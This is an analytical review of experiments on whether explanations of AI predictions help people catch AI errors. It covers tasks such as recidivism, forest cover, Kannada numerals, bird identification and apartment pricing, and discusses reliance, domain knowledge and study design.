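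So if many explanations did nothing for understanding or awareness of uncertainty on forest cover, people's inability to check them against what they knew about trees can't be the only reason. Perhaps unfamiliar features are harder to remember, or people take less interest in them. But explanations can improve understanding in more than one domain. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports that, in both domains it covered, people who saw counterfactuals about a model's confidence did better than a control group at task prediction, its test of understanding. Its results for trust and satisfaction were less consistent across the two domains. The paper suggests that participants' prior knowledge may be the reason, but this was a guess made after the results were in.

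### Calibrated trust and complementary performance

Fok and Weld classify both tasks as ones where the explanations did not enable verification, and they record no complementary performance on either. Their table gives each task one row and lists the explanation as feature importance, although the experiment tested four kinds. Their theory is about decision performance, and they explicitly set aside trust and understanding as goals, so explanations could improve calibrated trust on the reoffending task without contradicting their theory.

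Suppose an AI is right on 24 of 32 cases. Without explanations, a user accepts 18 of the 24 right predictions and rejects 3 of the 8 wrong ones, which gives 21 correct answers. With explanations, the user accepts 19 and rejects 4, which gives 23. Both overreliance and underreliance have fallen, so the user's trust is better calibrated. But the user would have got 24 correct answers by accepting every prediction.

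As before, let *p* be the AI's accuracy, *a* the share of right predictions the user accepts and *r* the share of wrong ones the user rejects. On yes-or-no questions, the user does better than the AI alone only when

*r* ÷ (1 − *a*) > *p* ÷ (1 − *p*).

The left side is how many times as likely the user is to reject a wrong prediction as a right one. The right side is the odds that the AI is right, here 3 to 1. The explanations raised the left side from 1.5 to 2.4, an improvement but still short of 3. A more accurate AI raises the right side, so its user has to be more selective for their rejections to help.

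People can also calibrate their trust by using the model's confidence, without checking its reasons. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020) describes an experiment in which people predicted incomes. Those who saw the model's confidence trusted the model more when its confidence was high. Explanations of individual predictions did not have this effect, nor did they make people's answers more accurate.

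Trusting a model more when it is more confident doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. Suppose a model is right on 90% of its 50 confident predictions and 60% of its 50 doubtful ones, for a total of 75 out of 100. A user who follows the confident predictions and uses their own judgement on the doubtful cases will also get 75 right if they are right on 60% of the doubtful cases. To beat the model, they would have to be more accurate than it is on those cases.

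The income experiment also suggests that familiarity with a subject does not guarantee that explanations will help. Most adults have some sense of how education and occupation affect pay, and probably a better one than of how arrests affect reoffending. Yet explanations did not help participants calibrate their trust in the income predictions, while feature contributions apparently did help with reoffending. Income may have been too easy to predict without explanations, or the explanations may have been worse.

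### How the two tasks differ

In the pilot study, 83% of people said they knew more about reoffending than about forest cover, but this is only a relative difference, and they might know very little about either. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports a study in which people recruited online read short descriptions of defendants from four datasets and estimated the chance that each would be rearrested within two years. They answered on a 30-point scale with no option for exactly 50%, so the researchers could count every estimate as a yes or a no.

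Sharad Goel, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that the team replicated Dressel and Farid's earlier finding that untrained people were about as accurate as a commercial risk tool. When the team changed the conditions and added datasets, algorithms were more accurate than people.

People who are bad at estimating the risk of reoffending may still know something useful about it. For example, they could object to a model that treated past arrests as a sign of lower risk. But people who wrongly feel well informed might reject more predictions, whether right or wrong, and the pilot study's question doesn't distinguish them from people with useful knowledge.

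The tasks also differ in how predictable they are. Reoffending depends partly on later events, whereas the trees are already there. If one task's features carry more information about the outcome, a sensible explanation will be a better sign of a correct prediction on that task, whatever the user knows.

Differences in the AI's accuracy can also make explanations seem more helpful on one task than another. Suppose an explanation teaches people nothing but makes them 10 percentage points more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong. Their accuracy on yes-or-no questions changes by 10 × (2*p* − 1) percentage points, where *p* is the proportion of the AI's predictions that are right. They gain 2 points on a task where the AI is right 60% of the time and 6 points on one where it is right 80% of the time, so the explanation looks three times as helpful on the second task. To attribute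 a difference between tasks to domain knowledge, researchers need to match the AI's accuracy across tasks or report acceptance of right and wrong predictions separately.

People also care more about crime than about hillshade. A participant may reject a prediction because they think it unfair to hold a defendant's age or background against them, even if they believe age is a good predictor. Such moral objections will sometimes lead people to reject correct predictions. Strong feelings may also make participants read the explanations more carefully. Either effect could change the results even if participants knew as much about one task as the other.

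The reoffending experiment was also larger. If its five groups were equal in size, each had about 156 people, compared with 112 for forest cover, so chance would affect the forest results more. Suppose an explanation improves appropriate reliance by 5 percentage points on one task, with a standard error of 2.3, and by 4 points on the other, with a standard error of 2.7. Only the first effect is statistically significant by the usual test, which requires an effect to be at least about twice its standard error. But the two effects differ by only 1 point, with a standard error of about 3.5. If explanations meet a standard on one task and miss it on another, that is therefore weak evidence that they work differently on the two tasks, unless researchers also test the difference between the effects.

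Asking participants to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion may have widened the gap between the tasks. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) notes that some studies, including Wang and Yin's, do this, while others show the suggestion at once. It cites an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who answered first were less likely to agree with the AI. A first answer about a defendant may be a considered opinion that people want to defend, whereas a first answer about forest cover is probably a guess. If so, answering first would have a larger effect on the familiar task, and the results might not apply to software that shows its prediction immediately.

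### Familiar and unfamiliar numerals

Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, kept the task the same and changed only the script. They recruited 96 native English speakers in the United States, Britain and Ireland and showed them handwritten numerals that a neural network had classified. Some came from MNIST, a standard set of 70,000 images of the digits used in English. Others came from a matching set in Kannada, a southern Indian language with its own symbols for the ten digits.

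This comparison removes several of the differences between the reoffending and forest cover tasks. Every participant judged both scripts, half of them starting with each. The network was about 96% accurate on both, and neither script is likely to arouse strong feelings. Ford and Keane also used a measure of image similarity to match the two sets of pictures. Each set had 21 images, of which the network had misread 9. With each reading, participants saw an example-based explanation consisting of the three most similar images from the network's training data.

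Before starting on a script, participants also saw a typical image of each numeral with its label, so nobody worked on the Kannada numerals without any information. They then rated their agreement that each reading was correct from 1 to 5, and also rated how helpful the explanation was. Ford and Keane counted an agreement rating of 4 or 5 as judging the network right, and 1 or 2 as judging it wrong.

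| | Familiar numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Right readings identified as right | 99.7% | 90% |
| Wrong readings identified as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Average correctness rating, right readings | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Average correctness rating, wrong readings | 2.15 | 3.15 |
| Average helpfulness rating, right readings | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Average helpfulness rating, wrong readings | 3.49 | 3.71 |
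| Seconds spent on right readings | 11.5 | 13.3 |
| Seconds spent on wrong readings | 15.4 | 15.4 |

The percentages seem to leave out people who were undecided. Ninety-six people judging 12 correct readings each would give 1,152 ratings, but the 90% for Kannada is 988 out of 1,097. The missing 55 are probably ratings of 3, and the familiar numerals had only 8 such ratings. The 43% is therefore probably a share of the people who were decided, more than half of whom thought a wrong reading was correct.

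Signal detection theory separates how well people tell right readings from wrong ones, *d′*, from their general tendency to accept readings, *c*. From the pooled percentages, *d′* is about 3.4 for the familiar numerals and 1.1 for Kannada, while *c* is about −1.0 and −0.7. These figures are rough because they ignore differences between people and because almost nobody rejected a right reading of a familiar numeral. But they suggest that participants were much worse at telling which readings were correct for Kannada than for familiar numerals, and no more inclined to accept them.

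The consequences would be larger outside the experiment, where the network makes far fewer mistakes. Suppose it reads 1,000 Kannada numerals and gets 40 wrong. People who judged them as these participants did would catch about 17 of the errors but reject about 95 correct readings. They would judge 88% of the readings correctly, whereas someone who accepted every reading would be right 96% of the time. With familiar numerals, they would catch about 31 errors and reject only 3 correct readings. This assumes that people respond the same way when errors are rare, but they may not.

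The participants lacked a sense of how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. Ford and Keane give the example of a handwritten 2 with a loop at the bottom. English readers know that it is still a 2, and that an 8 is different because its upper loop is closed. Few of them could tell which variants of *mūru*, the Kannada 3, are still a 3, even with a printed version in front of them.

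Research on human expertise fits this account. With practice, experts learn to take in familiar patterns as single units, which psychologists call chunking, but this helps them only in their own field. In research that Ford and Keane summarise, fingerprint experts were faster and more accurate than novices with fingerprints but behaved like novices with upside-down faces.

Examples may even make errors harder to spot for someone without this sense of normal variation. The method picks examples that resemble the image and influenced its classification. If the network misclassifies an odd-looking 3 as a 7, the method may well show three 7s that look similar. Someone who reads the script can still see that the image is a 3, but someone new to it sees four shapes that seem to match. Participants rated the explanations for misclassified Kannada numerals 3.71 out of 5 for helpfulness, slightly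 higher than those for misclassified familiar numerals.

Participants' overall trust and satisfaction, measured by questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the scripts, despite the large difference in error detection. The questionnaires alone would not have shown that familiarity mattered.

### What the explanations added

Every participant in Ford and Keane's study saw explanations for all the readings. The 34-point difference in error detection therefore shows that people are better at checking a familiar script, but not that explanations help them more with it. People who can read a numeral can see that the network has misread it without looking at similar examples.

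To find out whether familiarity makes explanations more useful, researchers need four figures for the share of errors that people catch:

(familiar with explanations − familiar without) − (unfamiliar with explanations − unfamiliar without).

With explanations, people in the experiment caught 77% of errors on familiar numerals and 43% on Kannada, but the published results don't show how many they would have caught without explanations. If the unaided figures were 80% and 40%, explanations lowered detection by 3 points on familiar numerals and raised it by 3 points on Kannada. If they were 70% and 45%, explanations raised detection by 7 points on familiar numerals and lowered it by 2 points on Kannada.

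Earlier experiments with familiar numerals give some reason to expect harm there. As Ford and Keane describe them, Kenny and colleagues compared people who saw this kind of example with people who saw none. The examples made misread numerals seem less wrong, though people still recognised them as errors. The examples had no similar effect on correct readings. Ford and Keane made no such comparison for Kannada, so their design can't establish their conclusion that examples help people judge correct readings of an unfamiliar script but not incorrect ones.

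*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which studies whether inaccurate explanations mislead people, criticizes earlier studies for using tasks where people have strong visual or logical intuitions and can find errors without help. On such tasks, how well people detect errors may have little to do with the explanation. The paper recommends tasks where people have to rely on explanations, such as those with tables of numbers. Most people also lack the knowledge to judge the explanations on those tasks, so experimenters still need a control group to separate the effect of the explanation from that of prior knowledge.

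Ratings of explanations have the same weakness. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* describes an experiment in which each of four groups rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, either counterfactual or causal, in either a familiar or an unfamiliar domain. People gave higher ratings to counterfactuals and in the familiar domain, and familiarity raised the ratings of both kinds of explanation by about the same amount. But all four groups saw explanations, and a high rating may only mean that the decision was easy to follow. In the numerals experiment, too, people found explanations most helpful when they could already see that the network was right.

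Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) made a similar comparison using photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds. They tested attribution maps, which colour the parts of an image that most affected the prediction. Fok and Weld report that these maps did not enable verification and that people and the AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. If a map highlights a terrier's ears, someone who knows that Norwich terriers have upright ears and Norfolk terriers have folded ones can use this to check the label, but most people can't. Breeds of terrier also look far more alike than a teapot and a bicycle do, so changing from objects to breeds makes the task harder as well as less familiar. Other researchers have varied difficulty within a single task, which is a better way to study its effect.

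### Differences in knowledge within one task

Comparing experts and novices on the same task removes the differences between tasks, but introduces differences between people. Ford and Keane mention two such experiments. Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf found that explanations raised experts' trust in a decision-support system but not novices'. Nourani, King and Ragan found that novices overestimated a system's accuracy even after seeing it make several mistakes, while experts' trust depended on whether they saw its successes or its errors first. Both results suggest that knowledge changes how people respond to an AI, although higher trust is an improvement only if the system is reliable enough to justify it.

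*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) was designed to separate the effect of knowledge from the effects of the task and the person. Its participants were computer science students and doctors. On one task, telling male monarch butterflies from females, the researchers taught only the students the difference. On another, telling two kinds of chest disease apart on X-rays, only the doctors already knew the difference. On a third, telling monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, the researchers taught both groups.

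The design can separate knowledge from other differences between the groups because each group is the expert on one task and the novice on another. Suppose knowledge adds *K* to a person's score, and being a student adds *G* for other reasons. Students then lead doctors by *K* + *G* on butterfly sexes, and doctors lead students by *K* − *G* on X-rays. The average of the two leads is *K*. The third task, where both groups have been taught, gives a separate estimate of *G*. All this rests on the explicit but doubtful assumption that a short lesson about butterflies is worth as much as medical training. The study used the design to examine trust. Using it with and without explanations, and counting the errors people caught, would test the effect of domain knowledge much better than comparing predictions about defendants with predictions about forests.

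Later evidence from single tasks does not clearly show that explanations help people more when they know more about the subject. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, describes an experiment in which an AI assessed factual claims and participants said how much they had known about each claim beforehand. Without an explanation, their average agreement with the AI was 53.5 on claims they knew something about and 55.7 on claims they knew nothing about. The figures were 55.3 and 59.2 with an explanation of the AI's verdict, and 50.8 and 52.6 with an explanation of its uncertainty.

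None of these differences between familiar and unfamiliar claims was statistically significant, and familiarity did not affect how participants judged the explanations. Participants said they relied more on their own knowledge when they had some, but they reported full knowledge of a claim only 2.5% of the time. The differences also measure agreement rather than error detection.

A stronger challenge comes from *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), where people judged whether a language model had solved problems correctly. The researchers chose participants without expertise across the whole set of questions, but some knew how to solve particular ones. When participants saw only the model's solution, those familiar with a problem judged the solution correctly 80.0% of the time, compared with about 47% for the two less knowledgeable groups.

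People who were familiar with a problem did best with the solution alone. Those who had no idea how to solve it did much better with explanations than without. Helpful explanations for them included the model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, and a text arguing both for and against the solution. For people who had some familiarity but weren't confident, the text arguing both sides was the most helpful.

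A simple version of the domain knowledge claim predicts the opposite, but this result fits Fok and Weld's theory that a good explanation lets people check an answer they could not have found alone. Someone who can't solve a problem may still be able to follow an argument and spot a bad step. The argument can also contain facts and objections that the solution alone leaves out.

However, the groups depended on what people happened to know about each problem, and people are more likely to know how to solve an easy problem than a hard one. They may have needed no explanation for the familiar problems because those problems were easy, so difficulty could explain part of this result too.

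## Do people spot AI errors about birds and house prices when shown the reasons?

In experiments, people often accepted an AI's wrong answers about birds and house prices even when shown its reasons, and some explanations made them do so more often. Many people know enough to judge these reasons, whereas few can judge reasons about forest cover. Birdwatchers know which warblers have grey heads, and almost anyone can see that three bathrooms are too many for a one-bedroom flat. This suggests that lack of knowledge isn't the main reason users miss errors.

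### Birds with matching and mismatched explanations

Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 136 people to identify birds from photographs with an AI's help. They recruited through birding and conservation groups and an online panel, and tried to avoid complete novices. They tested participants' knowledge with six photographs rather than asking them how much they knew. Three showed common birds, such as the herring gull, and three showed harder ones, such as the female hooded warbler, which looks very different from the male. A clustering algorithm then divided participants, based only on their test scores, into 83 "experts", who averaged 84%, and 53 non-experts, who averaged 39%. Only 45 of the 136 worked mainly in biology, conservation or the environment.

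Each participant identified 12 birds, first alone and then after seeing the AI's answer and an explanation. Some saw written explanations, which described features such as a grey head or a yellow belly. The others saw example-based explanations, which were the three most similar photographs from the AI's training data, without species names.

The AI was right on six of the 12 birds. The researchers chose the birds so that correct and incorrect explanations came equally often with right and wrong answers. They called an explanation correct if it matched the species the AI had named, even if that species was wrong.

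| | Photographs match the AI's answer | Photographs do not match the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI names the right species | It names a magnolia warbler, and all three photographs show magnolia warblers | It names a Nashville warbler, and the photographs show a painted bunting, a yellow-breasted chat and an American redstart |
| AI names the wrong species | All three photographs show the wrong species it has named | It calls a Tennessee warbler an orange-crowned warbler, and all three photographs show Tennessee warblers |

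When the AI is wrong, a "correct" explanation in this sense supports the mistake, and an "incorrect" one may point to the right answer, as it does for the Tennessee warbler. Correct explanations also need not be faithful to how the AI works, and incorrect ones can be. The mismatched photographs may accurately show how the AI judged the Nashville warbler, if it really found the bird similar to three other species.

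A user has to check a written description against both the photograph and the species. Anyone can see whether the bird in the photograph has a grey head, but only someone who knows the species can say whether a cerulean warbler should have one. One of the AI's descriptions wrongly gave the species a grey head. A description that passes both checks can still be of little use if it fits several species, and Morrison and colleagues concede that many of theirs were short enough to fit more than one.

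### Experts who gave up correct answers

The AI's help made both experts and non-experts more accurate.

| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, written explanations | 48.2% | 56.9% |
| Experts, example photographs | 45.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-experts, written explanations | 6.3% | 45.8% |
| Non-experts, example photographs | 8.3% | 43.0% |
| AI alone | | 50.0% |

Experts achieved complementary performance, meaning they were more accurate with the AI than either was alone. Non-experts improved far more than experts but stayed just below the AI's accuracy, as happens when people accept nearly all of its answers. On birds whose explanations matched the AI's answer, non-experts were right about 49% of the time, compared with 50% for someone who accepted every answer.

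Nobody in the experiment saw the AI's answers without explanations, so these gains may have come entirely from the answers. But the content of the explanations did make a difference when they were example photographs. Morrison and colleagues looked at cases where experts had identified a bird correctly before the AI gave a wrong answer. The experts kept their own answer 57% of the time when the photographs didn't match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time when they did.

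When the AI was right, matching photographs also made people who had first been wrong more likely to switch to its answer. The share who switched rose by 26 percentage points among non-experts and 16 points among experts, though the evidence for experts was weak. In signal detection terms, the photographs mostly changed how willing people were to agree with the AI, and did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Whether a written description matched the AI's answer made no reliable difference to either group.

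Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, applied a different statistical model to what appear to be the same 136 people's answers. They too found that people kept their correct answers more often when the explanation was incorrect. (One sentence in the 2024 paper states the reverse, but its figures agree with the later analysis.) Expertise raised final accuracy, while the correctness of the explanations had no significant overall effect on it. Incorrect explanations did the most harm to people who prefer to take in information as words, so knowledge of birds is not the only difference between users that matters.

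The comparison of experts with non-experts is less reliable than it looks. The accuracies in the table imply that non-experts identified only 46 birds correctly in 636 attempts on their own. Of these, relative self-reliance counts only the cases where the AI then gave a wrong answer, so the non-experts' figures are probably based on about two dozen cases, compared with more than 200 for experts. The measure also leaves out anyone who noticed that the AI was wrong but could not name the bird, and non-experts would often have been in that position.

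People don't need to know much about birds to notice that three photographs show three different-looking species, and non-experts did follow the AI less when the photographs were mismatched. But Morrison and colleagues had made mismatches equally common among right and wrong answers, so noticing one didn't help people tell whether the AI was wrong. The AI correctly identified 1,609 of the 1,864 photographs (86%) that the researchers chose from. Outside the experiment, it may produce mismatched examples more often when it is wrong, which would make mismatches a better warning.

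The experiment also varied how confident the explanations sounded. Some used words such as "definitely" and "clearly", some used phrases such as "might be" and "appears to be", and others used neither. Tone had no measurable effect on reliance, although earlier research with radiologists had suggested it could matter. Each participant saw only one explanation in each tone for each combination of answer and explanation, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. When asked which tone they preferred, 31 participants said it should depend on how confident the AI was.

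### When everyone has reference pictures

In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) tested 274 people, about half of them psychology students, and showed one group only the AI's answers. They did not expect participants to know about birds, so they gave everyone a reference picture of each species to partly make up for this.

Participants identified 12 birds before and after seeing the AI's answer, which was right for seven. One group saw highlights on the parts of the photograph that had contributed most to the answer. A second group saw the two most similar training photographs, and a third saw those training photographs with highlights. The last two columns of the table show relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

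| | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI | Switched to a right answer | Kept a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlights | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Examples | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Examples with highlights | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

All four groups finished more accurate than the AI, but people who saw explanations were no more accurate than people who saw only the AI's answers. People who saw examples, with or without highlights, kept their right answers less often than people who saw no explanation, by an estimated 1 to 25 percentage points. They also adopted the AI's right answers more often than people who saw only highlights. As in the experiment with birdwatchers, examples seem to have made people follow the AI more often whether or not it was right.

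These effects appeared only among participants who had been at least as accurate as the AI before seeing its advice, and who therefore had the most correct answers that they could change to wrong ones. Within this group, accuracy rose measurably only among those who saw no explanation, and the evidence for that rise was weak. Casolin and colleagues found these patterns through exploratory analysis and had not predicted them, so the differences between more and less able participants need another test.

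In the second part of the experiment, participants used the explanations to guess the AI's answers for four new photographs. When the AI was wrong and the examples all showed the species it had named, people who saw examples were 34 percentage points better at guessing its answer than people who saw only highlights. Examples helped people recognise what the AI had concluded but did not help them resist its mistakes. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' theory, which separates knowing what a model will predict from knowing when it is wrong. Casolin and colleagues doubt that the second part measured understanding, because someone can guess the AI's answer from a picture without knowing why the AI gave it.

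### Believable explanations of wrong answers

*HIVE* (2021) describes a similar problem with other ways of explaining how an AI classifies images. It tested four methods with nearly 1,000 people. These included GradCAM, which lays a heat map over the image to show which areas mattered, and ProtoPNet, which compares parts of the image with prototypes, or typical parts of training images, such as a particular species' wing. The explanations made people trust predictions even when the predictions were wrong, and they did not differ enough between right and wrong predictions for people to tell the two apart.

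*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to how these tests treated prototypes. Participants had to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, which people do inconsistently. They also saw the prototypes sorted by category and without scores showing how strongly each one matched the image, although many such models use those scores to make predictions. A careful user could have taken a weak match as a warning, so the tests may understate how much prototypes can help. The objections about sorting and missing scores do not apply to heat maps.

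Users may still prefer explanations based on parts. In *"Help Me Help the AI"* (2023), Kim, Watkins and colleagues interviewed 20 users of Merlin, a bird identification app. The users liked explanations that point to parts of the bird, as people do when explaining an identification to each other. They wanted practical help more than technical details, and said they would use explanations to decide when to trust the app, get better at identifying birds and give the app better input. The interviews can't show whether such explanations would help users catch a wrong identification.

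Morrison and colleagues point out that expert birders also use a bird's location and habitat to identify it, which their participants could not do. A birder using such an app outdoors can reject the AI's answer if they know that the species never visits the local marsh, however well the example photographs match. The experiments may therefore underestimate how well experts can spot AI errors in the field.

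### A one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms

Most adults know enough about homes to recognise some absurd valuations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) relied on this knowledge in four experiments with 3,800 people in the United States. Participants estimated the prices of flats on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with the help of a simple model.

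Everyone saw the same eight features of each flat, including its bedrooms, bathrooms, floor area and distance from the subway. For some participants the model used only the bathrooms and floor area, and for others it used all eight. Some could see how the model calculated a price, while others saw only the result. The researchers adjusted the two versions to give nearly identical predictions, so differences between the groups would come from how they presented the model. The version with two features was

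price = constant + $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group that worked without a model. Everyone practised on ten flats and learned their actual prices, then estimated the prices of 12 more. For each of these 12, the groups with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate.

The last two flats were unusual. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and the other was an invented flat of 726 square feet with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula priced the invented flat $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. The model overpriced both flats because it did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms.

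The error arose because the formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there were. Participants who could see the formula still stayed closer to the model's inflated price for the invented flat than people who saw only the prediction. People who could see the model's workings also made larger errors on the real flat. People without a model did best on that flat, although the model made people more accurate on ordinary flats.

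Participants who saw the formula with two features were the best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary flats, where participants would have done better to copy the model's prediction than to adjust it, they followed their model's predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the model with eight features.

New York prices are so high that people from elsewhere might not know what to expect. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and divided the prices by ten to match typical American homes. People who could see the model's workings were again worse at correcting its price for the flat with three bathrooms, so unfamiliarity with Manhattan prices was not the main problem.

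### Too many numbers or too little attention

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 new participants estimated the prices of all 12 flats before learning about the model. When they then saw the model's predictions and revised their estimates, those who could see its workings corrected its errors on the unusual flats about as well as everyone else.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why this experiment turned out differently. One is information overload. The numbers in a visible model may distract people from a flat's odd features, which those who price the flat first have a chance to notice. The other is anchoring, the tendency for an earlier number to pull later estimates towards it. In the first two experiments, people gave their estimate while looking at their guess of the model's prediction. Those who could see the simple formula guessed its high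 prices accurately, which may have pulled their own estimates up. In the third experiment, people looked at their own earlier estimate instead.

The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, left out the guess and tested whether people could correct the model if alerted to the problem. It used two invented flats with one bedroom and three bathrooms, one of them only 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a red warning about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, with a request to take it into account. Without the warning, people who could see the formula corrected the model less than those who couldn't, as before. The warning led people to correct the model more, and among those who saw it, the formula made no statistically significant difference.

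This is good evidence that people had relevant knowledge they were not using. It is weaker evidence that overload was the reason, because the message drew attention to a feature but also told people that the feature mattered and hinted that the model might be wrong. On the smaller flat, people who saw both the formula and the message still leaned towards correcting less, so the message may have reduced the harm without removing it.

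The overload account also doesn't easily explain the results for different numbers of features. If numbers on the screen distract people, eight coefficients should distract them more than two. Showing all eight did make people worse at guessing the model's predictions and at pricing ordinary flats. But the number of features had no strong effect on whether they corrected the model's large errors, so the researchers showed only two in the last experiment. Perhaps seeing the calculation made the price look justified. Before the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had similarly noted that people may follow a model more if they understand how it reaches its predictions. A warning could counteract either this effect or overload.

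A pilot for the third experiment suggests another way a visible model can interfere with checking. Participants priced each flat before seeing the model's prediction, but they had already seen its predictions for earlier flats. People who saw the simple formula gave first estimates closer to the predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers suspect that these people had begun to use the formula's prices for bathrooms and floor area. If so, the explanation changed the knowledge they needed to check it, and someone who had learned from the model that a bathroom adds $350,000 would find nothing odd when it priced a third bathroom that way.

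Pricing a flat before seeing the AI's advice is therefore a promising safeguard, but a limited one. Participants in both bird experiments also gave their own answer first, and those who then saw persuasive examples often gave up correct answers.

### Ranges of features for Dutch houses

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* reports a benefit from a different kind of explanation. The researchers tested 236 people on artificial data modelled on the Dutch housing market. Participants needed no knowledge of housing, though the survey asked whether they had recently bought or considered buying a house.

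 Participants did not need to know anything about housing, though the survey asked whether they had recently bought or considered buying a house.

The counterfactuals described changes that would have made the AI value a house €50,000 lower. An ordinary counterfactual gave a single value for each feature, while an interval counterfactual gave a range. In an invented example, the ordinary one might give a floor area of 95 square metres, and the interval one 90 to 100 square metres. Ranges may give people a better idea of how the AI responds to a feature than single values do.

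Participants first estimated the prices of 20 houses while looking at the AI's predictions, and learned the true price after each one. One group saw no explanations, and the others saw either scores for how much each feature mattered, ordinary counterfactuals or interval counterfactuals. Only the interval group made significantly smaller errors than the group without explanations. The groups with scores and ordinary counterfactuals also made smaller errors, but not significantly so. The three kinds of explanation did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not establish that intervals are better than the other two.

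For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without seeing the prediction first. Explanations made no significant difference to either estimate, so there was no clear evidence that people could apply anything they had gained from the intervals to new houses without the AI's help.

Finally, participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own for each of 30 houses. For half of the houses, the researchers hid three of the ten features. When all the features were visible, people who had seen intervals chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than people who had seen no explanations. When some were hidden, all the groups chose the AI's estimate most of the time, and explanations made no significant difference.

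Hiding features from people tests the effect of missing information, which is different from missing knowledge. Someone who knows exactly how a second bathroom affects a house's price can't use that knowledge without being told how many bathrooms the house has. It then makes sense for them to defer to the AI, whatever explanations they have seen before.

Choosing the AI more often was generally sensible, because participants tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But they chose without seeing the AI's prediction or an explanation for that house, so they had no reasons to check. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the intervals may have reduced the loss from using the AI too seldom overall. The study does not show that the intervals helped people identify the houses for which the AI's predictions were inaccurate. The researchers also did not vary the AI's accuracy, and they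 used house-buying experience only as a statistical control, so it is unclear whether experienced buyers benefited more from the explanations.

### Whether knowledge is necessary, and whether it is enough

The experiment with flats provides the clearest evidence that domain knowledge is not sufficient. Because the researchers assigned people to groups at random, those who saw the formula should have known as much about homes, on average, as those who did not. They still corrected the model less, so a difference in knowledge cannot explain the result. The warning message also supports this conclusion, since it led people to correct the model without teaching them how much a bathroom adds to a flat's price.

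The experts who gave up correct identifications are a second, less certain piece of evidence. Some of their first answers may have been lucky guesses, and a person guessing between two similar warblers has good reason to listen to advice. Someone can also be able to name a bird without being able to explain why three photographs of a similar species are misleading. A defender of the domain knowledge claim could reply that these experts lacked the particular knowledge that the explanation called for. That reply is fair only if researchers specify the knowledge in advance, for example by testing whether participants can tell the two species apart, because otherwise every missed error would count as proof of ignorance.

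It is harder to say whether users need domain knowledge. Non-experts accepted most of the AI's answers about birds, as we would expect if knowledge were necessary, but they could also notice mismatched photographs, which takes hardly any knowledge of birds. If mismatches are more common when an AI is wrong, novices could use them to catch some of its errors. Users would then need domain knowledge to judge whether a cited feature fits the species, but not for every useful check.

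These experiments can't settle the question, because none tested people who lacked the relevant knowledge both with and without explanations. Morrison and colleagues included non-experts but showed every participant explanations. Casolin and colleagues did include a group without explanations, but everyone in the study saw reference pictures. In the housing experiments, all participants had everyday knowledge of homes. A better test would vary both knowledge and explanations, and would let people reject the AI's answer without naming the right species.

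## How do people compare the cited reasons with what they know?

To override a prediction because of its reasons, a user has to read them, have some expectation to compare them with, notice a conflict, and decide that the conflict matters. Most experiments record only the final answer, so they can't show which step failed. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 26 people to think aloud as they worked. (This is a different team from Chen, Feng and colleagues, who wrote the theory paper.)

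Half the participants read census profiles and judged whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. The others read online biographies and chose among five professions, such as surgeon and professor. After five practice cases with feedback, everyone answered 16 cases alone, then saw the same 16 again with the AI's predictions. Eight predictions came with feature contributions, which appeared as bars beside the profiles and as coloured words in the biographies. The other eight came with the two most similar examples from the training data, each showing the AI's prediction and the true answer. The AI was right on five of the eight cases in each set.

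### Grounds for rejecting a prediction

Some participants rejected a prediction because they felt sure of the answer themselves. One saw that a profile described a truck driver, recalled that hauling private goods pays well because the job is tough, and decided to ignore the AI. Rejecting a prediction this way requires domain knowledge but not an explanation. People who had only a weak sense of the answer studied the explanation more closely and usually deferred to the AI if they found nothing to object to. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* similarly found that the longer people had spent forming their own opinion, the less likely the AI was to change it.

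Other participants found fault with the reasons. Their objections were often more complicated than the intuitions described in the theory paper, which were about which features matter and how. Some combined age, education and occupation into a "career stage" and complained that the model gave age too little weight. Another noticed that the model had picked out "university" in a biography but not "adjunct" in the phrase "adjunct clinical lecturer", which the participant took as a sign that the person wasn't really a professor. Such knowledge is hard to compare with an explanation that scores one word at a time.

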